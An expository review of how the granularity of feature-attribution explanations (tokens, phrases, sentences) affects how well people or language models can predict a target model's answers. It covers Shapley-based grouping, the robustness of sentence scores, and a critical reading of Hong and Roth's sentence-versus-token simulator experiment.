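# How the granularity of an explanation affects how well it helps predict a model's answers

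## Fine and coarse explanations, and the test of predicting a model

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's answer by scoring each part of the input for how much it influenced that answer. ("Feature" here means a part of the input, though it also commonly means a direction inside the network.) For a language model, the input is text, and the obvious part to score is the token, the piece of text the model reads as one item, often a word or part of a word. One can also score spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens such as phrases, or whole sentences. The piece that receives one score is the unit of the explanation. Granularity is the size of the units, which is fine when they are tokens and coarse when they are sentences or larger.

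An invented film review makes the difference concrete:

> The film opens with a long and lovely shot of the harbour, and for ten minutes I was completely happy. After that the plot wanders, the jokes fall flat, and the two leads seem like strangers. The music is not bad, but in places it is so loud that it drowns out whole lines of dialogue. By the end I was looking at my watch, and the man beside me had been asleep for an hour.

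Suppose a language model labels reviews as positive or negative, and it labels this one negative. We call it the target model because its answers are the ones we want to explain and predict. A minus sign marks a push towards "negative". If every word counts as one token, scoring by token gives eighty numbers, most of them close to zero. The largest are −0.30 for "flat", −0.22 for "wanders" and −0.20 for "asleep". In the third sentence, "not" gets +0.13 and "bad" gets −0.12. Scoring by phrase gives −0.36 for "the jokes fall flat", −0.25 for "the plot wanders", −0.23 for "asleep for an hour" and only +0.01 for "not bad". Scoring by sentence gives +0.26, −0.72, −0.06 and −0.33 for the four sentences. The phrase and sentence scores here are sums of the token scores, which is only one of several ways to score a group.

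All of these explain the same answer. The best level depends on the explanation's purpose, and one purpose is to predict what the model will do next.

### Prediction as a test of explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by knowing it when they saw it. They proposed experiments instead, including two in which a person tries to simulate the model. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output.

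Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task because asking people to invent edits does not scale. Their participants saw an edited input and predicted the target model's answer to it. Later experiments also used "counterfactual simulation" to mean predicting the target model's answer to a changed input after seeing an explanation of its answer to the original. Forward simulation means predicting the model's answer to the same input that the explanation is about. The simulator is whoever or whatever makes the prediction.

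Forward simulation is a flawed test when explanations reveal the target's answer, as many do. LIME, for example, a widely used attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the target's behaviour around one input, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore kept explained items and test items separate even in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the target's answers to new inputs, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the target was right on half and wrong on half. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by judging the review without considering the model.

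One of their counterfactual items shows how word scores are supposed to help a reader predict an answer. The target model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23, so a reader could infer that the answer would probably stay positive, and it did. In another item, an edit changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model's answer flipped to negative. LIME had given all three words weights smaller than 0.04, so a reader could not have predicted the flip from them.

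Accuracy on such items means little by itself, because a simulator can often guess the answer from the text alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), simulators that had not been given any explanations reached F1 scores (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 79.9% on a set of sentence pairs and 73.4% on a set of factual claims. Researchers therefore report the simulatability gain, which is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Suppose a simulator predicts the target's answers to 200 edited reviews. It gets 124 right (62%) without explanations, 130 with token scores and 138 with sentence scores, so the gains are 3 and 7 percentage points. If a third explanation misled it and it got only 118 right, the gain would be −3. Real gains can be about this modest. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*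 (2026) reports small improvements over matched baselines when language models act as simulators, and the results vary between simulators.

### Two kinds of model simulator

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model instead, though it may not predict as a person would. In the simplest setup, a language model reads the explanation in its prompt. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question about it, the target model's answer, and a new question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini predicted the target's answer to the new question twice, once without an explanation of the original answer and once with one. The prompt included the passage both times, so an explanation that quoted a sentence from it added only the information that this sentence mattered.

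In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) use a different kind of simulator, a student model that learns from explanations. They train one student on inputs paired with the target's answers, and an identical student on the same pairs with an explanation attached to each input. Both students then predict the target's answers to new inputs without explanations. The gain is the accuracy of the student trained with explanations minus that of the student trained without them.

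The explanations in this protocol for classifying reviews are highlights, which either include or exclude each token. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of training the student on them. Attention regularisation adds a penalty during training when the student's attention, the weights it gives to tokens, departs from the highlights. Multitask learning trains the student to predict the highlights along with the answer. To check that the protocol responds to good explanations, they used film reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment and marked the passages that supported the label. Attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. When they unmarked highlighted tokens at random, accuracy fell as more tokens were unmarked (a correlation of −0.72).

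The student protocol removes the explanations before the test because they could leak the target's answers. For example, an explanation could highlight the first few tokens of a review if the target's answer was "positive", and the next few if it was "negative". A simulator that saw these highlights at test time could decode the answer without learning anything about the target. Under this protocol, such explanations did no better than no explanation. Counterfactual simulation also gives some protection, since the simulator already has the answer that the explanation could leak and has to predict the answer to a different input.

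Some researchers do let a trained simulator see explanations at test time. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use the resulting accuracy to measure how much predictive information the simulator was given, and warn against reading it as a forecast of human scores.

Gain also differs from fidelity, which is how well the scores match what the target model does when someone removes or restores parts of the input. Pruthi and colleagues found that LIME ranked first among nine sets of highlights on both of their fidelity measures, but was among the least useful for teaching students. The rankings from the student protocol and from the fidelity measures correlated at only 0.39.

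### Unit size, number of units and text budget

Explanations rarely show every score. They show the top few, and "the top three" is a slippery instruction. Here is what it yields for the review, ranking units by the size of their scores and ignoring the sign:

| Unit | The top three | Words shown |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "flat", "wanders", "asleep" | 3 |
| Phrase | "the jokes fall flat", "the plot wanders", "asleep for an hour" | 11 |
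| Sentence | the sentences about the plot, the watch and the harbour | 60 |

The three sentences total sixty words, which is three quarters of the review. If they help a simulator more than three tokens do, that shows that a large extract helps more than three separate words, but it may not show anything about the effect of unit size itself.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished the form of an explanation's basic units from their number. They called the units cognitive chunks, after a term from psychology for a group of items that a person holds in mind as one, and asked whether people can handle as many rich units as simple ones. For example, "asleep for an hour" is four tokens but quite possibly a single chunk to a fluent English reader.

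A third quantity is the text budget, the total number of words that an explanation shows the simulator. When units are of similar length, the text budget is roughly the number of units times their size, so changing the unit size must also change at least one of the other two quantities. If the number of units stays at three, moving from tokens to twenty-word sentences multiplies the text by twenty. Holding the text at twenty words instead means comparing one sentence with twenty scattered tokens, which the simulator has to piece together. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so a result from one cannot substitute for a result from the other.

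Pruthi and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they compared attribution methods at a single level. Each method highlighted its top 10% of tokens, which would be eight words of the review, so every student received the same amount of explanation from its teacher. They also tried 5%, 20% and 40%, and the same two methods still performed best.

### What an ideal simulator would do with finer scores

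Suppose the explanation leaves nothing out and the coarse scores are sums of the fine ones, as in the review. A simulator with the eighty token scores can add them up to get the four sentence scores, so it can still predict anything it could have predicted from those four. A simulator with only the sentence scores can't recover the token scores. A score of −0.06 for the sentence about the music could mean that "not" and "bad" cancel out, or that none of the words matters much. The difference could matter if the task is to predict the target's answer after someone deletes "not".

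In symbols, let V be everything the simulator sees, and let R(V) be the accuracy of the best possible predictions from V:

R(V) = E[ max over answers a of P(a | V) ].

If x is the rest of the material, φ the list of fine scores, and g = G(φ) the coarse scores that a fixed rule G derives from them, then R(x, φ) ≥ R(x, g). An ideal simulator therefore never predicts worse, on average, with the fine scores than with the coarse ones. This is a case of Blackwell's theorem from the 1950s that a signal computed from another signal is never worth more than the original. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the theorem to explanations.

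Guo and colleagues also conclude that an ideal agent that already has the input and the model's answer gains nothing from an explanation that is a function of the two. Taken literally, this would make it pointless to compare levels of granularity, because an agent that knows exactly how the target turns inputs into answers needs no explanation at any level. The comparison is meaningful only if the simulator is unsure which target model it faces. If it knows the possible models and how likely each one is, the scores help it infer which one it faces, and the inequality still holds because token scores still add up to sentence scores.

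The claim that fine scores predict at least as well as coarse ones rests on four assumptions. The fine explanation includes every score, unrounded. The coarse scores depend on the fine ones and on nothing else about the target. Everything else the simulator sees is the same in both conditions. The simulator makes the best possible prediction from the information it has. The claim holds only on average, so coarse scores can still do better on a particular item by luck. It also allows a tie, which is expected when the extra detail has no bearing on the question.

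Real simulators fall short of the ideal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In classical information theory, it contains as much information as the plain text, but a predictor that cannot break the cipher can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. Adding up twenty token scores similarly makes their information easier to use, and a simulator that adds badly may predict better if it is given the total. Xu and colleagues also assume that a predictor can always ignore what it receives, which guarantees that extra information never hurts. A language model with eighty numbers in its prompt may be unable to ignore them, and so may a tired person.

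The extreme case is an explanation that consists of all the target's weights. Pruthi and colleagues note that a student could simulate the target perfectly from them, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that people could hardly use them. Guo and colleagues found a smaller gap between ideal and actual use when they had Qwen3-14B stand in for a person judging, from a list of a model's most important internal features, whether that model had learned from toxic comments. For an ideal agent, the value of the list stopped rising after three features. Qwen3-14B gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three and 4 points from five, but remained well short of the ideal.

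A simulator may also do worse with detail because it sees only some of the scores. No simulator can work out the top three sentences from "flat", "wanders" and "asleep", or the scores of those words from the top three sentences. Neither explanation contains the other, so the inequality doesn't show which is better, even for an ideal simulator.

Alternatively, the sentence scores may come from a separate test rather than from the token scores. For example, one can delete the whole sentence about the plot, run the target model again and record how much its answer changes. Deleting single words doesn't measure this, because without "flat" the sentence still complains of a wandering plot, and the answer may barely change. The sentence score can therefore contain information that the token scores lack, and even an ideal simulator could predict better with it. So if sentences help a simulator more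 than tokens do, and the difference isn't due to chance, at least one of the assumptions has failed. How useful the result is as advice about granularity depends on which one failed.

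## How scores change when words are grouped

How much a sentence score helps a simulator depends on how the score was computed. Many attribution methods remove parts of the input and record how the target model's answer changes. Even among these methods, there are several ways to score a sentence, and they can rank different sentences as most important.

### Scoring by removal

LIME makes many copies of a text, such as the film review, and deletes different words at random from each. It runs the target model on every copy, then fits a linear regression that predicts the target's score for a copy from the words that remain, with more weight on copies that are close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score. If copies with "flat" tend to score 0.30 lower than otherwise similar copies without it, "flat" gets −0.30.

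SHAP, another popular method, follows the same steps but weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised these in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are the units of text. Start with an empty text, restore the units one at a time in a random order, and note how much the target's score changes as each one arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols,

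φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of units, v(S) is the target's score when only the units in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S arrive before i. The values always add up to the difference between the target's score for the full text and its score for the empty one.

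### Several scores for one sentence

The formula works for units of any size, so we can score a sentence in two ways. We can add up the scores of its tokens, which gives an added score. We can also treat the sentence as a single unit to remove or restore, which gives a direct score.

Suppose a review contains the words "Would I watch it again? Tomorrow." and the target's score moves 0.6 towards "positive" only when "watch", "again" and "tomorrow" are all present. No other word matters. When the words are added back in random order, the score moves by the full 0.6 when the last of these three is added. Each of the three is last in a third of the orders, so each averages 0.2, which gives the question a total of 0.4 and the reply 0.2. If each sentence is added back as a single unit instead, each is last in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3.

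Researchers who work on large language models also use a third rule. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores within a sentence, which works against long sentences:

| Rule | "Would I watch it again?" | "Tomorrow." |
|---|---|---|
| Add the token scores | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Treat the sentence as one unit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average the token scores | 0.08 | 0.20 |

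The question ranks first under one rule, ties under another and comes second under the last, though the target model is the same throughout.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the Shapley value splits every joint effect equally among the words involved, so a sentence's direct score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. If a joint effect of size m needs k words from g different sentences, and one of those sentences contains j of the words, adding the word scores gives that sentence m × j/k, because each word gets m/k. Scoring the sentence directly gives it m/g, because the g sentences share the effect equally. The two scores agree if all the words are in one sentence, or if every sentence involved contains the same number of them.

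Adding up word scores and scoring sentences directly give the same result when an effect needs only two words. If both words are in one sentence, that sentence gets the whole effect, and if they are in different sentences, each sentence gets half. The two methods can differ only when an effect needs at least three words, but the difference can be large. For example, if nine of ten necessary words are in one sentence, that sentence gets 90% of the effect by addition and 50% by direct scoring.

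Direct scores can add information that token scores lack. For example, an additive model that adds 0.2 for each of the three words, regardless of the others, has the same token scores as the all-or-nothing model above. But its direct sentence scores are 0.4 and 0.2, while those of the all-or-nothing model are 0.3 and 0.3. Deleting "Tomorrow" lowers the all-or-nothing model's score by 0.6 and the additive model's by only 0.2. A simulator that is told it faces one of these two models can identify which from the direct scores, but not from the token scores.

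Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that added and direct scores agree if the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Neither condition is realistic for the sentences of a review. They recommend direct scores because added scores are not generally proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. Their simulations, which used ten numerical features instead of text, only partly fit the rule about pairs. When the features were independent, added and direct scores agreed for simple products of two features from different groups, as the rule predicts, but differed for more complicated functions of two features, contrary to the rule. They used estimates from 1,000 random samples, so sampling error may explain the difference.

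Neither kind of score shows whether the target treats a group as a unit. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues add up the strength of all effects that involve any of the group's words, then calculate the share that comes from effects involving the whole group. In a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that they had trained to classify film reviews, this share was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which splits the name "Blair Witch".

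### Why removing whole sentences may work better

Direct scoring also changes the texts the target model has to process. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) base two arguments for sentence-level explanations on this change in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*.

The first is that deleting scattered words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may behave strangely on it. They imagine a classifier that judges sentiment perfectly, except that it gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" flips the answer. An explanation based on that deletion would give "was" an importance it never has in natural text.

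Rychener and colleagues measured how far deletion shifts the input by removing either a random sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then compared BERT's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent text) of the altered passages with those of the originals. The distance between the two distributions was 8.6 for scattered words and 4.1 for sentences. They also trained a classifier to tell altered passages from intact ones by their embeddings. For BERT on Wikipedia, it was right 81% of the time when five words were missing and 57% when a sentence was missing, compared with 50% for guessing. The missing sentences were harder to detect even though an average sentence in these passages has about 27 words. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the classifier still spotted missing sentences 70% of the time on Wikipedia and 76% on the other sources,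 so removing whole sentences does not always prevent a detectable shift.

BERT and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, but researchers have the same concern about large language models. *Noiser* (2025) assumes that even minor changes to a text can push it outside what the model knows, and adds a little noise to the tokens' numerical representations instead of deleting anything. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, score whole sentences of a prompt and still guard against this shift. They train a second model to stand in for the language model, and can update it with the language model's answers to prompts with sentences missing. They found this update optional on standard benchmarks but useful at larger scale.

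Rychener and colleagues also argue that explaining by sentences takes fewer runs of the target model than explaining by words. Each unit can be present or absent, so n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Their passages average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which makes about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words but only 34 subsets of sentences. Twenty runs would cover 58% of the sentence subsets and practically none of the word subsets. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a regression can be fitted without running the model on every subset. But without further assumptions, it needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients to estimate, which is well over a hundred for the words of such a passage and about six for its sentences.

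Rychener and colleagues tested whether sentences give more faithful explanations, using a benchmark in which the target model decides whether a passage answers a question. The benchmark defines the correct explanation as the sentence that contains the answer. Their method, GUTEK, removes whole sentences and fits a regression. They compared it with methods that score tokens and add up the scores, on two target models, a classifier and a question-answering model. The table gives the overlap between the sentences each method picked and the correct one, with 100 as a perfect score.

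| Method | Runs with parts removed | Classifier | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, whole sentences | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, word scores added | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, word scores added | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Saliency, token scores added | none | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Random scores | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |

GUTEK beat LIME by a wide margin, even when LIME had ten times as many runs. However, the benchmark favours methods that work in sentences, because its correct answer is always a sentence. It also rests on the assumption that the target relied on that sentence. Saliency, which removes no text, uses the model's gradients to compute how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each token. When its token scores were summed within each sentence, it matched GUTEK on the question-answering model and fell 14 points short on the classifier. Token scores can thus locate the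 right sentence quite well, and much of LIME's deficit probably comes from estimating too many scores from too few runs on damaged text.

Finer units did better in a newer test with large language models. *TokenShapley* (2025) compares methods that trace a model's response to its sources. On 197 examples with Llama-3, its token-level Shapley scores were right 82% of the time, against 70% for a baseline that compares embeddings of whole sentences. The two methods are quite different, so the gap can't be attributed to unit size alone.

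### Whether sentence scores are more dependable

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) asked whether sentence rankings are more robust than token rankings. (Their experiment with people belongs under "What human readers can use".) They used SHAP to explain four classifiers from the BERT family on film reviews averaging 10 sentences, medical abstracts averaging 8 and Wikipedia articles averaging 117. In each test they took the top quarter of units from two rankings of the same text and measured the overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The sentence scores were direct unless stated otherwise.

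The agreement test compares two classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. The two BERT classifiers gave the same answer to 98% of the film reviews, so a dependable method should explain them similarly. Their explanations had the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of the reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Across the four classifiers, the median overlap on reviews and abstracts was 5 to 22 points higher for sentences than for tokens. On Wikipedia articles, it was 4 to 25 points higher for tokens.

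In the untrained-model test, Zafar and colleagues compared explanations of a trained classifier with explanations of a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. Low overlap between the two is good, because an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. Overlap was lower for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and data. For BERT on film reviews, the two sentence-level explanations had nothing in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for token-level explanations.

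These numbers should be compared with chance, because a quarter of the sentences is a much smaller set than a quarter of the tokens. The following calculation is ours, not Zafar and colleagues'. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, so two random rankings agree perfectly a quarter of the time and have nothing in common three quarters of the time. For the top 20 of 80 tokens, two random rankings practically never agree perfectly, and they have nothing in common about once in 840 pairs. With eight sentences, which is closer to the reviews and abstracts in the study, two random rankings agree perfectly 4% of the time and have nothing in common 54% of the time.

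The 53% perfect agreement is far above chance, so the two BERT classifiers really did share their top sentences. The lack of any perfect agreement on tokens means little, because a single swap among dozens of tokens spoils a match. The 49% in the untrained-model test is roughly what random rankings of eight sentences would produce. Random rankings have a median overlap of zero for eight sentences and about 14% for eighty tokens, so sentences would score about 14 points better than tokens on the untrained-model test even if every score were noise. On film reviews, sentences scored better for three classifiers, by 11 to 17 points.

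Wikipedia articles have enough sentences to avoid most of this problem. Sentences overlapped less than tokens in both tests on these articles. Sentences may therefore have done better in the untrained-model test for the same reason they did worse in the agreement test.

Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model. Sentence rankings were more consistent from run to run than token rankings in all twelve combinations, by 12 to 67 points. When they instead calculated sentence scores by adding token scores, the sentence rankings were more consistent in only three of the twelve. The stability evidently came from having fewer scores to estimate. SHAP had a budget of 2,048 model runs plus two for each unit, enough to cover every subset of eleven sentences but only a negligible share of the subsets of 200 words. More model runs should make the token scores more stable too,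 but would take more compute.

Stable scores can still be a poor guide to the target's behavior. In a fidelity test, Zafar and colleagues removed units in order of importance until the classifier changed its answer, then measured how much text they had removed. For BERT on film reviews, the answer changed after they removed 15% of the text using single-token scores, 61% using direct sentence scores and 68% using added sentence scores. Direct scores did better than added scores in all twelve combinations, and single tokens did better than both. The measure puts sentences at a disadvantage, because removing a sentence also removes its neutral words. It may also favor tokens, if removing a review's strongest words changes the answer partly because the remaining text is odd.

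### What a sentence score hides

Grouping words can reveal an effect that token scores obscure. Jullum and colleagues point out that when several features carry the same information, the Shapley value divides the credit among them, so each one looks minor. If a reviewer calls a film dull, slow and tedious in one sentence, each of those words may get a small score while the sentence gets a substantial one.

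A drawback of grouping words is that opposite effects cancel, as "not" and "bad" did in the film review. This can happen even when a group is scored directly, by removing it whole. If "superb" and "dreadful" have equal, opposite and independent effects, "The acting is superb but the script is dreadful" scores zero. The sentence then drops out of any list of the most important sentences, even though changing "dreadful" to "decent" could flip the target's answer.

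Showing a whole sentence can also suggest connections that the target model never made. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a simple classifier's answer on a negative review. LIME picks out the word "worst". The top sentence in GUTEK's ranking contains the same word and shows that the reviewer meant the villain and not, say, the screenplay. The paper counts this context as an advantage, but the classifier works from word frequencies and ignores word order. Moving "worst" to a sentence about the screenplay would therefore not change its answer. A reader who thought the answer depended on "worst" describing the villain could easily predict that it would.

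## Sentences against single words for a language-model simulator

In June 2026, Hong and Roth published what may be the most direct comparison of sentence and token explanations for a model simulator. GPT-5-mini predicted a target model's answers 11 to 17 percentage points more accurately with the top sentence than with the top token. But the sentences also gave GPT-5-mini far more text, and it may not have had the passage that the questions were about, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the size of the unit.

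### The experiment

The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension dataset. People wrote several questions about each Wikipedia passage in it, and some of the questions look answerable but are not. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. In one pair, about a passage on the Islamic State, the first question asks what the group proclaimed itself in 2015, which has no answer because the passage dates the proclamation to 2014. The follow-up asks what type of group it is. Given the target's answer to the first question, the simulator predicts the target's answer to the follow-up.

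The three target models are Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, open models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find out what a target's first answer depended on, Hong and Roth used MExGen, which removes parts of the passage and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. They scored the sentences first, then the words inside the highest-scoring sentence (see "Starting coarse and adding detail where it matters"). The top token therefore always comes from that sentence, even if the answer depended more on a token elsewhere in the passage.

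Fixed templates turned the scores into English. One question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer is "Arthur Woolf". The top sentence has 29 words. It reports that Woolf, a British engineer, invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. The three templates give:

| Explanation | What the simulator reads |
|---|---|
| Token | The most important token for the model's prediction is "Arthur". |
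| Sentence | The model mainly relies on the sentence "A method to lessen … compound engine in 1805." |
| Both | The sentence explanation, followed by: Within this evidence, the most important tokens are "Arthur". |

Hong and Roth also tried three explanations in freer prose. For the first, a language model rewrote the selected sentence and tokens as one fluent sentence. For the second, the target explained its answer after giving it. For the third, the target reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the simulatability gains in exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it is the same as the target's answer.

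| Explanation | Average words | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 10 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence | 36–37 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both | 45–46 | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Rewritten by a model | 31 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Target's explanation after answering | 21–26 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Target's reasoning before answering | 31–36 | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The gains for the rewritten explanations and for those given after answering are calculated from the published counts of improved and worsened predictions. The same counts imply +8.4 for Qwen with both units, so the +8.8 may be a misprint. The results are similar on F1, which here gives partial credit for shared words. Sentences gain 17.5, 12.0 and 16.3 points, and tokens change the score by −0.4, −1.4 and +1.4.

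For Llama, the sentence corrected 265 of GPT-5-mini's predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, while the token corrected 58 and made 62 wrong. The token's results could occur even if it had no effect, as long as GPT-5-mini's predictions vary a little between runs. Hong and Roth report setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. But in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer posted code that calls GPT-5-mini and an error message that rejects any temperature except the default of 1. A forum post is weak evidence, but some of the changed predictions may be due to chance.

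Hong and Roth also varied the number of units. Each cell gives the gains for one, two and three units:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | +16.9, +15.4, +17.7 | +9.9, +14.7, +16.4 | +14.7, +12.5, +16.4 |
| Tokens | −0.3, +1.0, +0.1 | −1.1, +0.4, +1.8 | +0.6, +0.7, 0.0 |
| Both | +8.9, +7.2, +8.1 | +8.1, +7.6, +8.6 | +8.8, +7.5, +7.8 |

Averaged over the targets, the gain from sentences rose from 13.8 points with one sentence to 16.9 with three. Most of the increase came from Mistral, and a second sentence lowered the gain for the other two targets. Adding more tokens hardly helped.

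### A better unit or just more text

Hong and Roth conclude that sentences are the most useful form of attribution for a simulator and that single words are weak or noisy. Their comparison holds the number of units equal but not the amount of text. Excluding the template's own wording, which takes seven words in the sentence explanation and nine in the token explanation, a one-sentence explanation contains about 29 words from the passage and a one-token explanation contains one. Even three tokens supply only a tenth as much text as one sentence. The experiment therefore can't show whether 29 well-chosen words from across the passage would have helped as much as one sentence.

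The top token also sometimes repeats part of the answer, which GPT-5-mini already has, so it adds almost no information. In the Woolf example, it is the first word of the answer. In another published example, the target answers "pseudo-sciences" and the top token is "pseudo". This overlap is probably common, because the scores measure how much less probable the answer becomes without a given word, and a model that copies its answer from a passage depends heavily on the words it copies. But in the film review, the answer is "negative" and the top token is "flat", which the simulator could not have guessed from the answer alone. Tokens may therefore do worse in this experiment than they would for a classifier.

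A more serious problem is that GPT-5-mini may never have seen the passage. Hong and Roth's formula for the task includes the passage, and the description under "Two kinds of model simulator" follows the formula. But the prompts in their Appendix F contain only the first question, the target's answer, the follow-up question and, in one condition, the explanation. The instructions mention a shared context, but the prompts don't include one. The appendix also describes the simulator as observing only these items.

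If the printed prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a text it could not read. It could guess from memory, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a May 2024 knowledge cutoff and the passages come from much older Wikipedia articles. It could also reply "NA", which the prompt prescribes for unanswerable questions. An explanation that quotes a sentence supplies some of the missing text. Suppose the follow-up to the Woolf question asks when he invented his method. The quoted sentence contains the answer, 1804, unlike the token "Arthur". GPT-5-mini could then predict the target's answer by reading the sentence, without learning anything about the target.

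In a control experiment with Llama, Hong and Roth replaced the top sentence with a random one and averaged the results of three random draws. Random sentences gained 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. Supplying arbitrary text from the passage thus accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain.

The true share may be even smaller. The passage about the Islamic State has five sentences, so if the random draws could include the top sentence, they would pick it a fifth of the time. Those draws alone would contribute 3.4 of the 4.5 points, and the other sentences would gain only about 1.3 points on average.

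So the choice of sentence matters a great deal. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that the gains come from meaningful attribution. But the top sentence might help because it reveals something about how this particular target answers questions, or simply because it is the most relevant sentence for the follow-up. It usually contains the answer to the first question, if there is one. If the follow-up tends to concern the same part of the passage, the top sentence is also more likely than a random one to contain the second answer. A search tool that had never run the target model could find the top sentence by matching words in the first question.

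The random control can't separate these explanations, but two changes to the experiment could. One is to compare the top sentence with the sentence that best matches the first question, chosen without using the target. The other is to print the whole passage in both conditions, so that a quoted sentence adds no new text.

Some of Hong and Roth's other results suggest that relevance accounts for much of the gain. The explanations rewritten by a language model are nearly as long as the sentence explanations but gain only about 2 points. In the Woolf example, the rewritten version keeps the patent of 1805 and drops the invention of 1804. It explains the first answer just as well but gives a simulator less information for answering a different question. Missing facts can't fully explain the small gain, because the rewriter also received the tokens, and tokens caused problems even when the full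 sentence was present.

The models' own reasoning allows a better test, because Hong and Roth also had GPT-5-mini predict one model's answers from another model's reasoning. If reasoning helps mainly by describing the model being predicted, using another model's reasoning should remove most of the gain.

| Target being predicted | With its own reasoning | With reasoning from the other two models |
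|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 (Mistral), +22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.3 (Llama), +17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +20.1 (Llama), +21.8 (Mistral) |

Borrowed reasoning kept roughly nine tenths of the gain. Each target's own reasoning worked best, so it contains something specific to that model, but most of its value comes from information about the passage and the question. Hong and Roth draw the same conclusion. A sentence copied from the passage is unlikely to be much more specific to the target, since all three targets read the same passage and the sentence contains no trace of the model that used it.

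### When a token spoils a sentence

The combined explanation did worse than the sentence alone, even though it contains the same sentence, word for word, plus a remark that names one word in it. Missing text therefore can't explain the difference. An ideal simulator could ignore the remark, but with it included, GPT-5-mini lost nearly half of the gain for Llama, about 40% for Qwen and about a fifth for Mistral.

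Out of 1,204 predictions for each model, the combined explanation fell behind the sentence by 97 for Llama, about 76 for Qwen and about 22 for Mistral. The published counts limit how many predictions can differ between the two conditions. Even if as many differ as the counts allow, the gaps for Llama and Qwen are at least three times their standard errors, assuming the question pairs are independent. The gap for Mistral could be due to chance, but with three units it grows to 8 points, close to the gaps for the other two models.

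Adding the token to the sentence reduced both the number of predictions the explanation corrected and the number it spoiled. For Llama, corrections fell from 265 to 167 and spoiled predictions from 61 to 58. For Qwen, corrections fell from 271 to 169 and spoiled predictions from 94 to 68, and for Mistral from 215 to 164 and from 96 to 67. GPT-5-mini seems to have relied less on the sentence when the token was added, rather than being led into a new set of mistakes.

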